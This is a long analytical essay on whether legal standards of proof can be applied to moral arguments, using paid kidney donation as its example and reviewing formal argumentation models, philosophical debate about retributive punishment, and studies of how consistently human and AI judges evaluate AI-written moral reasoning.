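A defeasible logic draws conclusions from facts, rules that have exceptions, and a ranking of those rules. Such logics differ in how they handle conflicts between equally strong rules. An ambiguity-blocking logic accepts neither conclusion and ignores both in later reasoning, while an ambiguity-propagating logic carries the doubt over to anything that depends on the disputed claim. Carneades blocks ambiguity, so when the arguments for and against the claim that most sellers would regret selling their kidneys are equally strong, that claim adds nothing to the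 case against sales.

In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) report that Governatori had earlier matched proof standards to kinds of defeasible reasoning. Preponderance of the evidence corresponds to provability with ambiguity blocked, and proof beyond reasonable doubt corresponds to provability with ambiguity propagated. A lower standard, substantial evidence, requires only some support for the claim. A claim that meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones.

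Governatori and Maher show why one case may need two standards, using an example in which two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict about whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. The law presumes people not guilty and compensates defendants found innocent. Under a logic that blocks ambiguity throughout, the disputed evidence has no effect, so the defendant is not guilty and receives compensation, although nobody has refuted the evidence of responsibility. If the logic instead propagates ambiguity throughout, no conclusion about compensation follows.

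Their annotated logic lets the user attach a kind of provability to each premise of a rule. Here the rule on compensation requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is not guilty. There is no such proof, so the general rule against compensation applies and the defendant receives nothing.

Governatori and Maher also show that a stricter standard for a premise doesn't always make the overall result more cautious. In the compensation case, the stricter standard leads to a definite refusal where a looser one would have led to an award. Similarly, if the law banned kidney sales by default and made an exception for freely consenting sellers, requiring stronger proof of consent would make it easier to conclude that a sale was illegal.

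### Equal evidence in three models

In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Roberta Calegari and Giovanni Sartor use the burden of persuasion to settle conflicts that the arguments leave open. Their method first labels each argument accepted, rejected or undecided without considering burdens, then reconsiders the undecided ones. An argument for a claim with a burden must prevail over every counterargument that hasn't been rejected, and every step leading to it must be free of doubt. Otherwise, the method rejects it. Calegari and Sartor leave different standards of proof as a possible extension.

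Suppose the argument from lives saved depends on enough people continuing to donate kidneys without payment. One survey suggests that enough would continue, an equally good one suggests that too few would, and there is no other evidence. The results depend on the model and its settings:

| Model and setting | "Enough would continue" | "Too few would continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Bench-Capon, scintilla of evidence | Established | Established |
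| Atkinson and Bench-Capon, beyond reasonable doubt | Not established | Not established |
| Prakken and Sartor, default burden on supporters of sales | Defensible | Defensible |
| Prakken and Sartor, inverted burden on critics | Justified | Overruled |
| Calegari and Sartor, burden on supporters of sales | Rejected | Accepted |
| Calegari and Sartor, burden on critics | Accepted | Rejected |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's tests treat the two surveys alike, so neither side can win. The other two models give the same result as each other if the critics have the burden of persuasion, but not if the supporters have it. In that case, Prakken and Sartor's model leaves the question open, while Calegari and Sartor's accepts that too few people would continue to donate. The supporters fail to prove their premise in both models. But in Calegari and Sartor's, the critics could also use the claim that too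 few would donate as a premise, for example in an argument for spending public money on recruiting unpaid donors, although the evidence for it is no better than the evidence against it.

Calegari and Sartor face a similar choice about the reasons behind a conclusion. In their malpractice case, it is uncertain whether the doctor followed medical guidelines, and she has to prove that she wasn't negligent. The basic method concludes that she was negligent but leaves open whether she followed the guidelines. An optional further step also accepts that she didn't follow them. This makes the whole account consistent, but that factual finding rests only on her burden of proof.

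Models can also disagree when the evidence does not conflict. Suppose the only evidence that payment would attract donors is the survey in which many people said they would sell a kidney, and nobody argues against it. In Freeman and Farley's model, the argument is credible but falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Zeno, it meets that standard, because there is no con argument and no argument for an alternative. On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scale, it is established beyond doubt, since nothing attacks it.

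A panel that agreed to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and to use a formal definition of it, could therefore still disagree about whether one unopposed survey was enough. Its members would also have to choose a model, and so decide what to conclude when no one argues against a claim, which side loses when the arguments are evenly balanced, and whether doubts carry over from one claim to the next. They could try several models on small cases like these and keep the one whose verdicts seemed right, but to judge the verdicts they would already need some idea of how much support is enough, which they had hoped to get from the model.

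## What happens when a proof standard is applied to a moral conclusion

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts of a 70% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about seven in ten of those days. Nobody can check in this way whether the argument from lives saved deserves a weight of 0.7, because there is no record of how often moral arguments with that weight have turned out to be right. DNA evidence sometimes shows that a jury convicted the wrong person, but no later discovery will settle the weight of a moral argument. A legislature that permitted kidney sales would find out how many patients lived and how the sellers fared, but it would still have to decide whether the lives saved made up for what happened to the sellers.

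*Humility, Not Doubt*, an article about criminal punishment, calls it a category mistake to attach numerical levels of confidence to moral claims. On this view, people can test factual claims, but they justify a moral claim by arguing for it and seeing whether it fits with their other beliefs. The article replies to Kolber's *Punishment and Moral Risk* (2018), which uses such numbers. Kolber thinks nothing depends on exact figures, since people could instead say they were "extremely confident" or "somewhat confident". He adds that a punishment would be harder to defend if nobody could express any level of confidence that it was deserved.

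Kolber's numbers measure how sure someone is, whereas a weight can also measure how much a reason matters. Evaluators can explain what the distance between two weights means by saying what would change their minds. Suppose the law would save 1,000 lives a year. One evaluator would still support it if it saved only 100, while another would change sides if it saved fewer than 900. A panel could use answers like these to decide what counts as a large lead.

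The panel could also check whether an evaluator's weights are consistent. Someone who gives exploitation a high weight when poor people sell kidneys, but a low one when they take dangerous jobs in mines, should be able to explain the difference. But two evaluators could pass this test and still weigh the kidney argument in opposite ways.

### Ranking values instead of weighing arguments

In 2003, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon published a model called value-based argumentation, which needs no numbers. Like Dung's model, it starts with a graph of arguments that attack one another, but it adds the value that each argument promotes. An audience is an ordering of those values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds for every audience.

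Suppose one argument supports legal kidney sales because they save lives, and another supports a ban because it protects the poor. Each attacks the other. An audience that ranks saving lives above protecting the poor accepts the first, and an audience with the opposite ranking accepts the second. Bench-Capon calls an argument subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. Both arguments here are only subjectively acceptable.

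Suppose a supporter of sales adds that a ban harms the poor by driving them to illegal brokers. This argument attacks the case for the ban and promotes the same value, protection of the poor.

| Arguments | Audience that ranks life first | Audience that ranks protection first |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved against protection | Accepts permission | Accepts the ban |
| The same, plus the argument about illegal brokers | Accepts permission | Accepts permission |

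The argument for permission is now objectively acceptable, although the audiences still rank the two values differently. The supporter has answered the objection by appealing to the value the objectors care about most. The audiences would split again if someone answered the new argument, for example by showing that a legal market would harm many more poor people than illegal brokers do.

"Objectively acceptable" therefore means that a conclusion is accepted however an audience ranks the values in the graph, given the arguments so far, not that it is true. This is easy to check for a short list of values, since three values have six possible orderings and five have 120. The model's main weakness for moral questions is that a ranking ignores amounts. An audience that puts life first will accept a law that saves one patient and exploits a thousand sellers. Numerical weights can account for amounts,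 but then someone has to explain what the numbers mean.

### Agreement under extreme standards

Ruth and Omar, two invented evaluators, use the 2009 version of Carneades to judge the kidney argument. Ruth gives the strongest argument for permission a weight of 0.7 and the strongest argument against it 0.5. Omar reverses these weights. Both use the panel's earlier thresholds. Clear and convincing evidence requires the strongest supporting argument to outweigh the strongest opposing one by more than 0.3, and proof beyond reasonable doubt also requires the strongest opposing argument to weigh less than 0.2.

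| Standard | Ruth accepts | Omar accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Permission and its denial | Permission and its denial |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Permission | The denial of permission |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Neither | Neither |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Neither | Neither |

Ruth and Omar hold opposite views, but they agree under three of the four standards. Under the scintilla standard, they both accept the claim and its denial, because there is some argument for each. Under proof beyond reasonable doubt, they accept neither, because there is a serious objection to each.

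We can learn little about the AI model's argument from this agreement. Suppose the model rewrites the argument so well that Omar raises the weight of lives saved from 0.5 to 0.8. Under preponderance, he would switch sides and agree with Ruth. Under the scintilla standard and proof beyond reasonable doubt, his verdicts would stay the same, even though he had changed his mind about the main question. Similarly, two examiners would always agree if they both passed every student or both failed every student.

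A very strict standard is useful if some claims can meet it. Ruth and Omar would presumably both accept beyond reasonable doubt that a surgeon may not take a kidney from a sleeping patient who never agreed to give one. The standard would then separate that claim from the one about kidney sales. But it would not help a panel compare two arguments about contested questions, since both would probably fail it.

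Intermediate thresholds can also produce or remove agreement without anyone changing their mind. If clear and convincing evidence required a lead of only 0.15, Ruth would accept permission and Omar would accept its denial. A panel that set its thresholds to maximize agreement would tend to end up with a standard that nearly all claims met or nearly all failed. Reports of how often evaluators agreed should therefore also include how many claims they accepted.

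### Finding out what people disagree about

An explicit standard is more useful for showing why evaluators disagree. Ruth and Omar might reach different verdicts for any of these reasons:

- **A premise.** Omar thinks payment would put off more donors than it attracted, so for him the argument from lives saved doesn't apply. Evidence about donation could change his verdict.
- **A weight.** They accept the same premises, but Ruth cares more about lives saved and Omar more about exploitation. More evidence about donation wouldn't help, though comparing other cases of risky paid work might.
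- **The threshold.** Both give the arguments 0.7 and 0.5, but only Ruth thinks that lead is large enough. They need to discuss how bad each kind of mistake would be.
- **The burden of proof.** Both give each side 0.6, but they disagree about which side should lose a tie.

People often differ in more than one of these ways, but not every difference affects the result. Suppose Ruth gives the argument from lives saved a weight of 0.7 and Omar gives it 0.6, and both give exploitation 0.5 and the donor's freedom 0.4. Omar also thinks payment would put off too many unpaid donors, which leaves him only the argument from freedom in favor of permission. Under preponderance, Ruth accepts permission because 0.7 exceeds 0.5, and Omar rejects it because 0.4 does not. Their different weights for lives saved don't affect the result, since 0.6 also exceeds 0.5.

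Ruth and Omar can find the decisive difference by trying each other's answers one at a time. If Omar used Ruth's weight for lives saved, he would still reject permission, because the argument would still not apply. If he used her view about unpaid donors, he would accept permission by 0.6 to 0.5. They should therefore discuss unpaid donors rather than whether lives saved deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7.

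This works only if the evaluators report their real reasons. Someone who already opposes kidney sales could choose weights that lead to a verdict against them. Asking for the weights before announcing the standard would make this a little harder, as would applying the same weights to other arguments.

### Reasonable doubt about free will

Several philosophers and lawyers have demanded a legal standard of proof for moral or philosophical premises. Most are arguing about retributivism, the view that the state should punish offenders because they deserve it. In *Free Will and Reasonable Doubt* (2009), Benjamin Vilhauer applies the criminal standard to the premise that offenders have free will, meaning whatever control over their actions people need to be morally responsible. In *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* (2015), he restates the argument and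 credits Derk Pereboom with first proposing this use of the standard, in 2001.

Vilhauer starts from the premise that people need better reasons to harm someone than to benefit them. Retributive punishment does serious harm and is legitimate only if the offender acted freely. He concludes that nobody should inflict it while there is reasonable doubt about whether the offender did. He also argues that anyone who thinks debate about free will can lead to the truth has to accept that such doubt is possible.

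In Vilhauer's example, neuroscientists force an implant on a man named Skip. The device can randomly take over his practical reasoning and make him do terrible things, and nobody can know whether it will. If Skip did something terrible, it would seem wrong to punish him severely, because the device might have caused it. Vilhauer thinks doubts about free will in general should count against severe punishment in the same way.

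Caruso (2020), in *Justice without Retribution*, points out that people demand strong justification for harm, both in court and elsewhere. A newspaper, for example, should verify a tip before printing it if the story could end a politician's career. Caruso thinks defenders of retributive punishment must likewise make a convincing case that people deserve to suffer for what they do, and that it is not enough to say the arguments against free will are inconclusive.

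In the strongest reply, *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, Atiq (2018) observes that jurors have to be nearly certain that the defendant pulled the trigger and intended to kill, but nobody asks them whether human beings have free will. The criminal standard therefore requires them to be very confident only that, if people have free will, the defendant deserves punishment. Atiq thinks there can be good reasons for this. To deter murder, for instance, the state must make sure that the people it punishes for murder are murderers, which it can do without settling whether people have free will.

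Kolber, who agrees with Vilhauer that the standard should apply to more than the facts of the case, has a partial answer. Huey Newton, accused of shooting a police officer in California, said he had been shot first and was unconscious when the officer was shot. The court required proof beyond reasonable doubt that he was conscious. Kolber sees no obvious reason to treat whether anyone has free will differently. But the evidence about Newton's wound distinguished him from other defendants, while doubts about free will apply to everyone. Atiq's reply shows that the criminal standard doesn't already commit courts to Vilhauer's conclusion. It has less force against the example of Skip, which relies on a moral judgement, not on what courts do.

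### From one premise to several

Jeppsson (2020), in *Retributivism, Justification and Credence*, extends the demand to three premises. Harsh retributive punishment is right only if people are morally responsible, retributivism is the correct theory, and the state can find out how much punishment each crime deserves. If the premises are independent, someone who is 90% sure of each should be about 73% sure of all three. Learning that equally able philosophers disagree might lower that person's confidence in each premise to 80%, and so in all three to 51%.

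In Daily Philosophy's *Retributivism and Uncertainty*, Jeppsson uses a restaurant bill to explain how disagreement should affect confidence. If she works out that each friend owes 45 dollars, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic says 47, she should become less sure of her answer. They can check the bill with a calculator, but nobody can check a claim about what people deserve that way. According to Jeppsson, arguments about desert eventually depend on intuitions, and no one is entitled to assume that theirs are the best.

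*Humility, Not Doubt* rejects this use of disagreement, arguing that differences of opinion show nothing about the truth of a moral claim without a further argument for expecting people to converge on moral truth. This is a good objection to deciding moral questions by a vote. It is weaker against Jeppsson, who needs only the claim that when able people reach different answers by similar methods, some of them must be mistaken, and we might be among them. She doesn't say that disagreement proves retributivism false.

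Criminal punishment also assumes that the conduct was wrong. In *Extending the Golden Thread?* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Tomlin applies the presumption of innocence to the making of criminal laws. As Kolber describes the argument, if people support proof beyond reasonable doubt because punishing someone who shouldn't be punished is wrong in itself, they should apply the same standard to whether the conduct ought to be a crime. Kolber says reasonable people dispute whether drug possession, gambling, prostitution and insider trading are wrong. Tomlin's argument also applies to laws that make selling a kidney a crime. The state could still refuse to license hospitals to use paid donors, since this punishes no one.

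One might reply that breaking a democratically made law is wrong in any case, because other people have restricted their own behaviour to obey it. Kolber thinks that wrong is usually less serious than the offence itself. During Prohibition, a man with a bottle of whisky may have flouted the law, but the state punished him for possessing alcohol. A stronger reply is that a legislature also takes a moral risk by leaving conduct legal, because it fails to protect victims while it waits until no reasonable person doubts that the conduct is wrong. Tomlin's standard is therefore more convincing for conduct like gambling, where the main risk is to the person who chooses it, than for conduct that harms others.

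Kolber applies a high standard to the whole case for punishing someone. He counts nine claims that a typical retributivist has to accept, including that people have free will, that suffering is a fitting response to wrongdoing, that this defendant did what the prosecution says, and that the sentence is proportionate. Someone who is 95% sure of each is only 63% sure that the punishment is justified. To be about 95% sure overall, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

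The legal scholar Larry Solum objected that Kolber's claims aren't independent. Kolber replies that he asks how confident people are in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these confidence levels is correct even if the claims are related, though the levels may be hard to estimate.

Kolber calls the confidence needed to punish despite moral uncertainty the "justificatory standard of proof". He argues that it should be high for retributivists because mistakes about guilt aren't the only ones that lead to undeserved punishment. A man framed by his former lover doesn't deserve punishment, and neither does a man who broke the law but lacked free will. Kolber doesn't insist that the standards for guilt and moral justification be identical, but he thinks retributivists can't explain why they should be far apart.

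Atiq replies that retributivism, as he understands it, forbids people to knowingly or intentionally inflict undeserved punishment, but doesn't forbid them to risk doing so. He compares punishment to a vaccine that prevents a debilitating disease but occasionally kills. If enough people receive it, someone will almost certainly die, yet many would still think it right to offer the vaccine. Similarly, a state that punished enough offenders would punish some undeserving people even if it was 95% sure about each one, so Kolber's standard can't prevent undeserved punishment.

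Atiq is right that retributivists can accept some risk. But an offender with a 50% chance of being undeserving has a much stronger complaint than one with a 5% chance. Atiq's rule also wouldn't forbid convicting someone whose guilt was as likely as not, since the court wouldn't know that the defendant was innocent. He has to object to such a conviction on other grounds, such as its poor effect on deterrence.

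### Whether any contested claim could pass

An objection to all these proposals is that hardly any contested moral claim could meet the standard. A claim is contested when informed people disagree about it, and if that disagreement is enough to create reasonable doubt, an evaluator can reject every contested claim without reading the arguments for it, including the claim that the state should abolish retributive punishment.

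Supporters of the standard can answer that they don't need to prove that claim, because withholding punishment is the safer option. Jeppsson thinks everyone should agree that undeserved punishment is worse than too little punishment, and she favours a system based on rehabilitation. This answer works only if some alternative does much less harm. Kolber thinks consequentialists, who judge punishment by its effects, have less reason to demand a high standard, because failing to punish may leave people unprotected from crime.

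Alternatives to retributive punishment may also have to meet a high standard. Caruso would replace such punishment with a system modelled on public health, which could detain dangerous people much as quarantine confines people with an infectious disease. He says this arguably needs less justification than punishment because it isn't intended to harm anyone. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, applies the high standard to such detention too. In earlier work, Shaw gave reasons for thinking Caruso's system could meet it, or could at least be a major part of an approach that did. Vilhauer, in later work on punishment without free will, argues that people would consent to a standard of evidence low enough to allow the convictions needed to prevent a collapse into lawlessness.

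Neither allowing nor banning kidney sales is clearly safer. Whichever side had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt would probably lose, so assigning the burden of proof would decide the question before anyone had considered the arguments.

### What to record when a claim fails

A claim and its denial can both fail a proof standard. If the threshold is 90% and an evaluator is 60% sure that the law should permit kidney sales, neither that claim nor its denial, at 40%, is proved. Similarly, in the debate about free will, Caruso and Jeppsson both say that their arguments need to show only that retributivists haven't justified the harm they want to inflict, not that retributivists are wrong.

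An evaluator therefore needs a way to record that neither the claim nor its denial meets the standard. A form that offers only "accept" and "reject" makes undecided people look like opponents. Under the scintilla standard, the evaluator should also be able to record that both the claim and its denial pass.

*Epistemic Blame and the Normativity of Evidence* considers the rule that people may believe a claim only if their evidence sufficiently supports it, and must otherwise suspend judgment or disbelieve it. When a claim has merely failed a strict standard, suspending judgment is the better default, because disbelief would need its own reason. Nickel (2010) argues in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis* that someone with adequate but inconclusive evidence can either believe a claim or suspend judgment about it. If so, two careful evaluators could report different beliefs about the same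 evidence, so asking them whether the claim met a stated standard is more informative than asking whether they believe it.

The evaluator should record whether a claim is proved separately from what to do if it isn't. For the kidney argument, the first entry might be "neither permission nor its denial is established beyond reasonable doubt", followed by the weights. If a decision is necessary, a second entry could give the default and the reason for it, such as "keep the present law, because changing it has drawbacks".

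Vilhauer's treatment of praise shows that the same unproved claim can be enough to justify one action but not another. He thinks it is wrong to inflict serious blame on someone if there is reasonable doubt that they acted freely, but that praise that harms nobody is justified as long as there is reasonable doubt that they acted unfreely. On his view, someone who can't tell whether people have free will should refuse to punish a thief because he deserves it, but can still thank a rescuer.

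## Tests of whether evaluators agree about AI moral arguments

People who evaluate AI-written arguments usually use a rubric, a list of criteria with scoring instructions, rather than a proof standard. Studies of rubrics still provide some evidence about whether evaluators can agree that premises are enough to support a conclusion, because several evaluators often score the same arguments and the criteria sometimes include sufficiency.

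### Questioning a model about its own argument

Henselmans and colleagues tested whether AI models could defend their moral verdicts. They took 200 ambiguous dilemmas, in which neither action is clearly better, from an existing benchmark called MoralChoice. Nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's Llama 3.3, answered them in their own words.

The researchers separately tested the reasoning each model produced before its verdict and the justification it gave with the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first matched each text to one of Walton's argumentation schemes, then reworded that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. If the text had been the kidney argument, for example, one question might have been how likely payment is to attract more donors. The tested model answered the questions, and two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, independently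 scored its answers.

The judges scored each answer from 1 (did not meet the condition) to 3 (fully met it) on Govier's three conditions of acceptability, relevance and grounds (Govier's term for sufficiency). They then scored the whole defence on acceptability, relevance and what the researchers call global sufficiency, which means that the defence deals adequately with the critical questions as a set. A defence failed if it got a 1 on any of these.

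Each scored cell held one judge's scores for one defence, and 18.2% of the 6,778 cells were failures. Most failures concerned grounds or global sufficiency, few concerned acceptability, and almost none concerned relevance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, and together they accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. The other seven models failed in between 1% and 13% of theirs. Llama's figure is partly an artefact, because the model often ignored the required answer format and the judges scored the wrong text.

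Models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale in any condition. This may be because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. The reasoning and the justification also used different schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model whose reasoning the researchers could read.

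Low-scoring answers contained more hedging. Answers with poor grounds were about as long as those with good grounds, but they used words like "might", "may" and "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the rest. Models contradicted themselves or gave up their position in only 2.1% of cells. More often, they weakened a claim after a question challenged it.

Weakening a claim can be the right response to criticism. Suppose a critic asks the AI model whether payment would discourage unpaid donors, and it replies that this might happen in some countries. The reply makes the model's claim more accurate if the evidence differs between countries, but it is evasive if it only serves to avoid the question. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scale can't distinguish these cases. They also searched the defences for explicit concessions, such as "you're right", but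 96.7% contained none.

A proof standard would help with part of this problem by making evaluators settle which claim they were judging before they asked whether it had enough support. "Payment might save lives" needs much less support than "payment will save lives". Evaluators would still have to decide whether the weaker claim was strong enough to justify changing the law.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

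The two judges agreed about failure in 89.6% of 3,389 paired cells, and human reviewers settled the other 352. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because failures were uncommon, and two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random which defences to fail.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. If *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, then

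kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each judge failed 18.2% of cells at random, both would fail the same cell 0.182² = 3.3% of the time and both would pass it 0.818² = 66.9% of the time, so they would agree on about 70% of cells. With observed agreement of 89.6%, kappa is (0.896 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702), or roughly 0.65.

This is an estimate from the published totals, since Henselmans and colleagues don't report a kappa. The two judges may have marked different shares of the cells as failures, and the published failure rate may include the reviewers' corrections. The paper's appendix also counts a disagreement whenever the judges differ about failure on any dimension, so its count would include some cells that both judges failed for different reasons. The researchers have released each judge's scores, which should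 allow an exact calculation.

The same rough calculation for each model gives about 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, and about 0.75 or more for the others. The judges therefore agreed least about the two models that failed most often. They also disagreed mostly about whether the support was enough. They differed about whether an argument failed on grounds in 2.0% to 3.7% of score pairs, depending on the question, and about whether it failed on relevance in at most 0.1%. They hardly ever found irrelevant premises, so the low figure for relevance doesn't show that they were good at recognising them.

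In another recent test, the set of responses with higher raw agreement had lower agreement after correcting for chance. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports how often three AI judges gave a response the same score from 0 to 4. They did so 81.0% of the time on one set of responses, with an average kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.26, and 72.4% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.39. Most scores in the first set were near the top of the scale, which made chance agreement more likely.

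Kappa doesn't show whether the judges are right. Both judges in the moral test were among the nine AI models tested. There is some evidence that neither simply favoured itself. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on global sufficiency about as often as Claude did, and the two judges disagreed about only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's cells. But the judges could still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

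Comparisons with human judges support this worry. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a small study of reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Three AI judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, but they did not match the humans' judgments well enough to replace them. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges each accepted more responses as appropriate than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Combining the AI judges did not make the results more valid. In terms of proof standards, the AI judges may have shared a lower threshold than the stricter clinician.

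### How well people agree about sufficiency

Researchers had measured human agreement about sufficiency before AI judges were common. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, had three annotators decide whether arguments from student essays gave enough evidence for their claims. After discussing 20 arguments together as training, the annotators judged 433 independently and agreed on 91.07% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. The AI judges in the moral test had almost the same raw agreement but a lower estimated kappa of 0.65. One reason for the difference is that about a third of the arguments in the full essay collection were insufficient, so chance accounts for less of the annotators' agreement.

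The remaining disagreements had recognisable causes. One essay's claim that too much television "can" harm communication skills needs only a single example, but annotators often overlooked such words and marked the argument insufficient. One annotator seldom marked long arguments insufficient. Annotators also differed over how many examples were needed to support another essay's claim that cities provide "many" opportunities. Stab and Gurevych thought clearer guidelines on these points could improve agreement. A proof standard wouldn't correct the misreading of "can", but it might help annotators decide how many examples are enough.

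Agreement was lower in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). Three annotators scored 304 arguments from debating websites on 15 qualities, from 1 to 3. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest alpha for any pair of annotators was only 0.44 on whether the premises gave enough support for the conclusion, and 0.27 on whether the argument also answered foreseeable objections.

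At least two of the three annotators gave the same score on this last question for 98% of the arguments. But three people choosing at random among three scores would do so 78% of the time, and more often if they all favored the same score. Here, the majority gave 231 of the 304 arguments the lowest score.

The two studies used different texts, scales and training, so it is hard to say why the first found so much more agreement. Answering a yes-or-no question about a student's essay may be easier than scoring an argument on a website on a three-point scale. Neither study gave annotators a proof standard, so each annotator had to decide how much support counted as enough.

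Later work has added AI annotators. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues found that language models scored arguments consistently and agreed moderately well with experts on most qualities. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), models compare pairs of arguments on the same topic, and one of the qualities they compare includes sufficiency. Pairwise comparison needs no threshold, but the better argument may still not be good enough.

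Some datasets on argument quality record how many annotators gave each score but not which ones, according to the survey *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025). Researchers using these datasets can't tell whether disagreement comes from one annotator who consistently demands more support or from several who sometimes change their minds.

### What the moral test lacks

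The test by Henselmans and colleagues resembles a proof standard in one respect, because a defence fails if it scores below a minimum. The critical questions also require the model to answer even unsupported challenges, as in the shifting burden theory.

However, the judges weren't told how much support was enough. Their instructions referred to "adequate" reason, so one judge could require support that slightly outweighed the objections while another required support that clearly outweighed them. The test also didn't assign a burden of persuasion. A model had to answer every question, but a failed defence didn't make its verdict false or replace it with another, and the judges had no rule for evenly balanced reasons.

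The judges also scored each defence separately, without weighing the reasons for its verdict against the best case for the opposite verdict. If one model defended paid kidney donation and another defended a ban, both could get full marks. This scoring suits a test of whether models can justify whatever position they take. But a reader who has to choose between the two positions also needs to know which has the stronger reasons, and whether they are stronger by a large enough margin.

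### Moving the disagreement into a rubric

A more detailed rubric seems likely to make evaluators agree more. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote a separate rubric for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, with over 23,000 criteria in total. They weighted each criterion from −3, for a severe fault, to +3, for something essential. An AI judge then decided whether a model's reasoning met each criterion, and a formula combined these decisions and the weights into a score.

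In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back because a climber, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric gives +3 for explaining that turning back could delay medical discoveries, +2 for noticing that Alex is the strongest climber, and −3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague. The criterion closest to testing whether the support is sufficient gives +3 for explaining how the reasoning justifies the conclusion. The absolute values of the rubric's weights add up to 51, so a response could score well by listing the right considerations without showing that they support its conclusion.

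Two experts who checked model responses against the rubrics agreed with a kappa of 0.75, which Chiu and colleagues call excellent. But the experts answered fairly narrow questions, such as whether a response considered the loss of grant funding. Each rubric's writer and a reviewer had already decided what a good response should mention and how much each point should count.

Ruth and Omar, the two invented evaluators, could agree on every criterion and still give the kidney argument different scores. Suppose they both find that it explains how payment would save lives and that it respects donors' freedom, but that it doesn't answer the objection about exploitation. Ruth weights these criteria 3, 2 and 1, so the argument earns 5 of 6 points. Omar weights them 2, 1 and 3, so it earns only 3. If a single rubric fixed the weights, their scores would match, but only because someone else had decided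 how much exploitation matters.

Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one action, and other experts did the same for the opposite action. The two sets of reasoning had almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. This suggests that the rubrics weren't biased towards particular conclusions, but the scores also didn't show which of two well-argued conclusions had enough support.

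In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. Under the benchmark's own instructions, criteria should be general enough for most good responses to meet them, and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria and rewrote those it flagged as breaking this rule, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they changed 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same responses.

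In a dilemma about refusing medication, one original criterion required a response to explain that refusal would leave the user's therapist unsure how to proceed. The new version requires the practical implications of refusing, such as the effect on future treatment, so a response can easily meet it without mentioning the therapist's uncertainty.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. Their results show that some low scores came from narrow criteria. But weak reasoning can also meet more general criteria more easily, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. They acknowledge that rubrics of this kind can't test whether an argument is logically sound or whether its recommendation fits the rest of its reasoning.

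The figure of 44% also depends on who applies the rule. When three AI judges checked the human-written criteria for a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 passed 52% of the criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57% and Kimi K2.5 70%. All three passed 43% and all three failed 24%, so they disagreed about the remaining third. This is partly because the instructions require criteria to be "general" but also "highly specific" to the case, and evaluators can reasonably differ about how to do both.

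Other experiments suggest that much of the agreement between AI judges comes from sharing a rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges that wrote their own rubrics agreed barely more than chance, and giving them a common set of dimensions raised their agreement more than any other change. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clarifying an existing rubric would help. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, clarifying the rubric increased agreement between AI judges but didn't detectably change their agreement with experts. On HealthBench, a collection of conversations about health, it didn't detectably change the judges' agreement with one another either.

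A stated proof standard might have the same limits. It could make evaluators more consistent without improving their verdicts, or leave their verdicts unchanged because they weigh the reasons differently.

### The experiment still needed

A search of recent preprints found no study that randomly assigned evaluators to judge moral arguments with or without a stated proof standard. In similar experiments with mock jurors, verdicts changed when researchers stated the standard as a number, but those jurors decided questions of fact. *Agreement Without Alignment* changed the wording of rubrics but not how much support evaluators should require.

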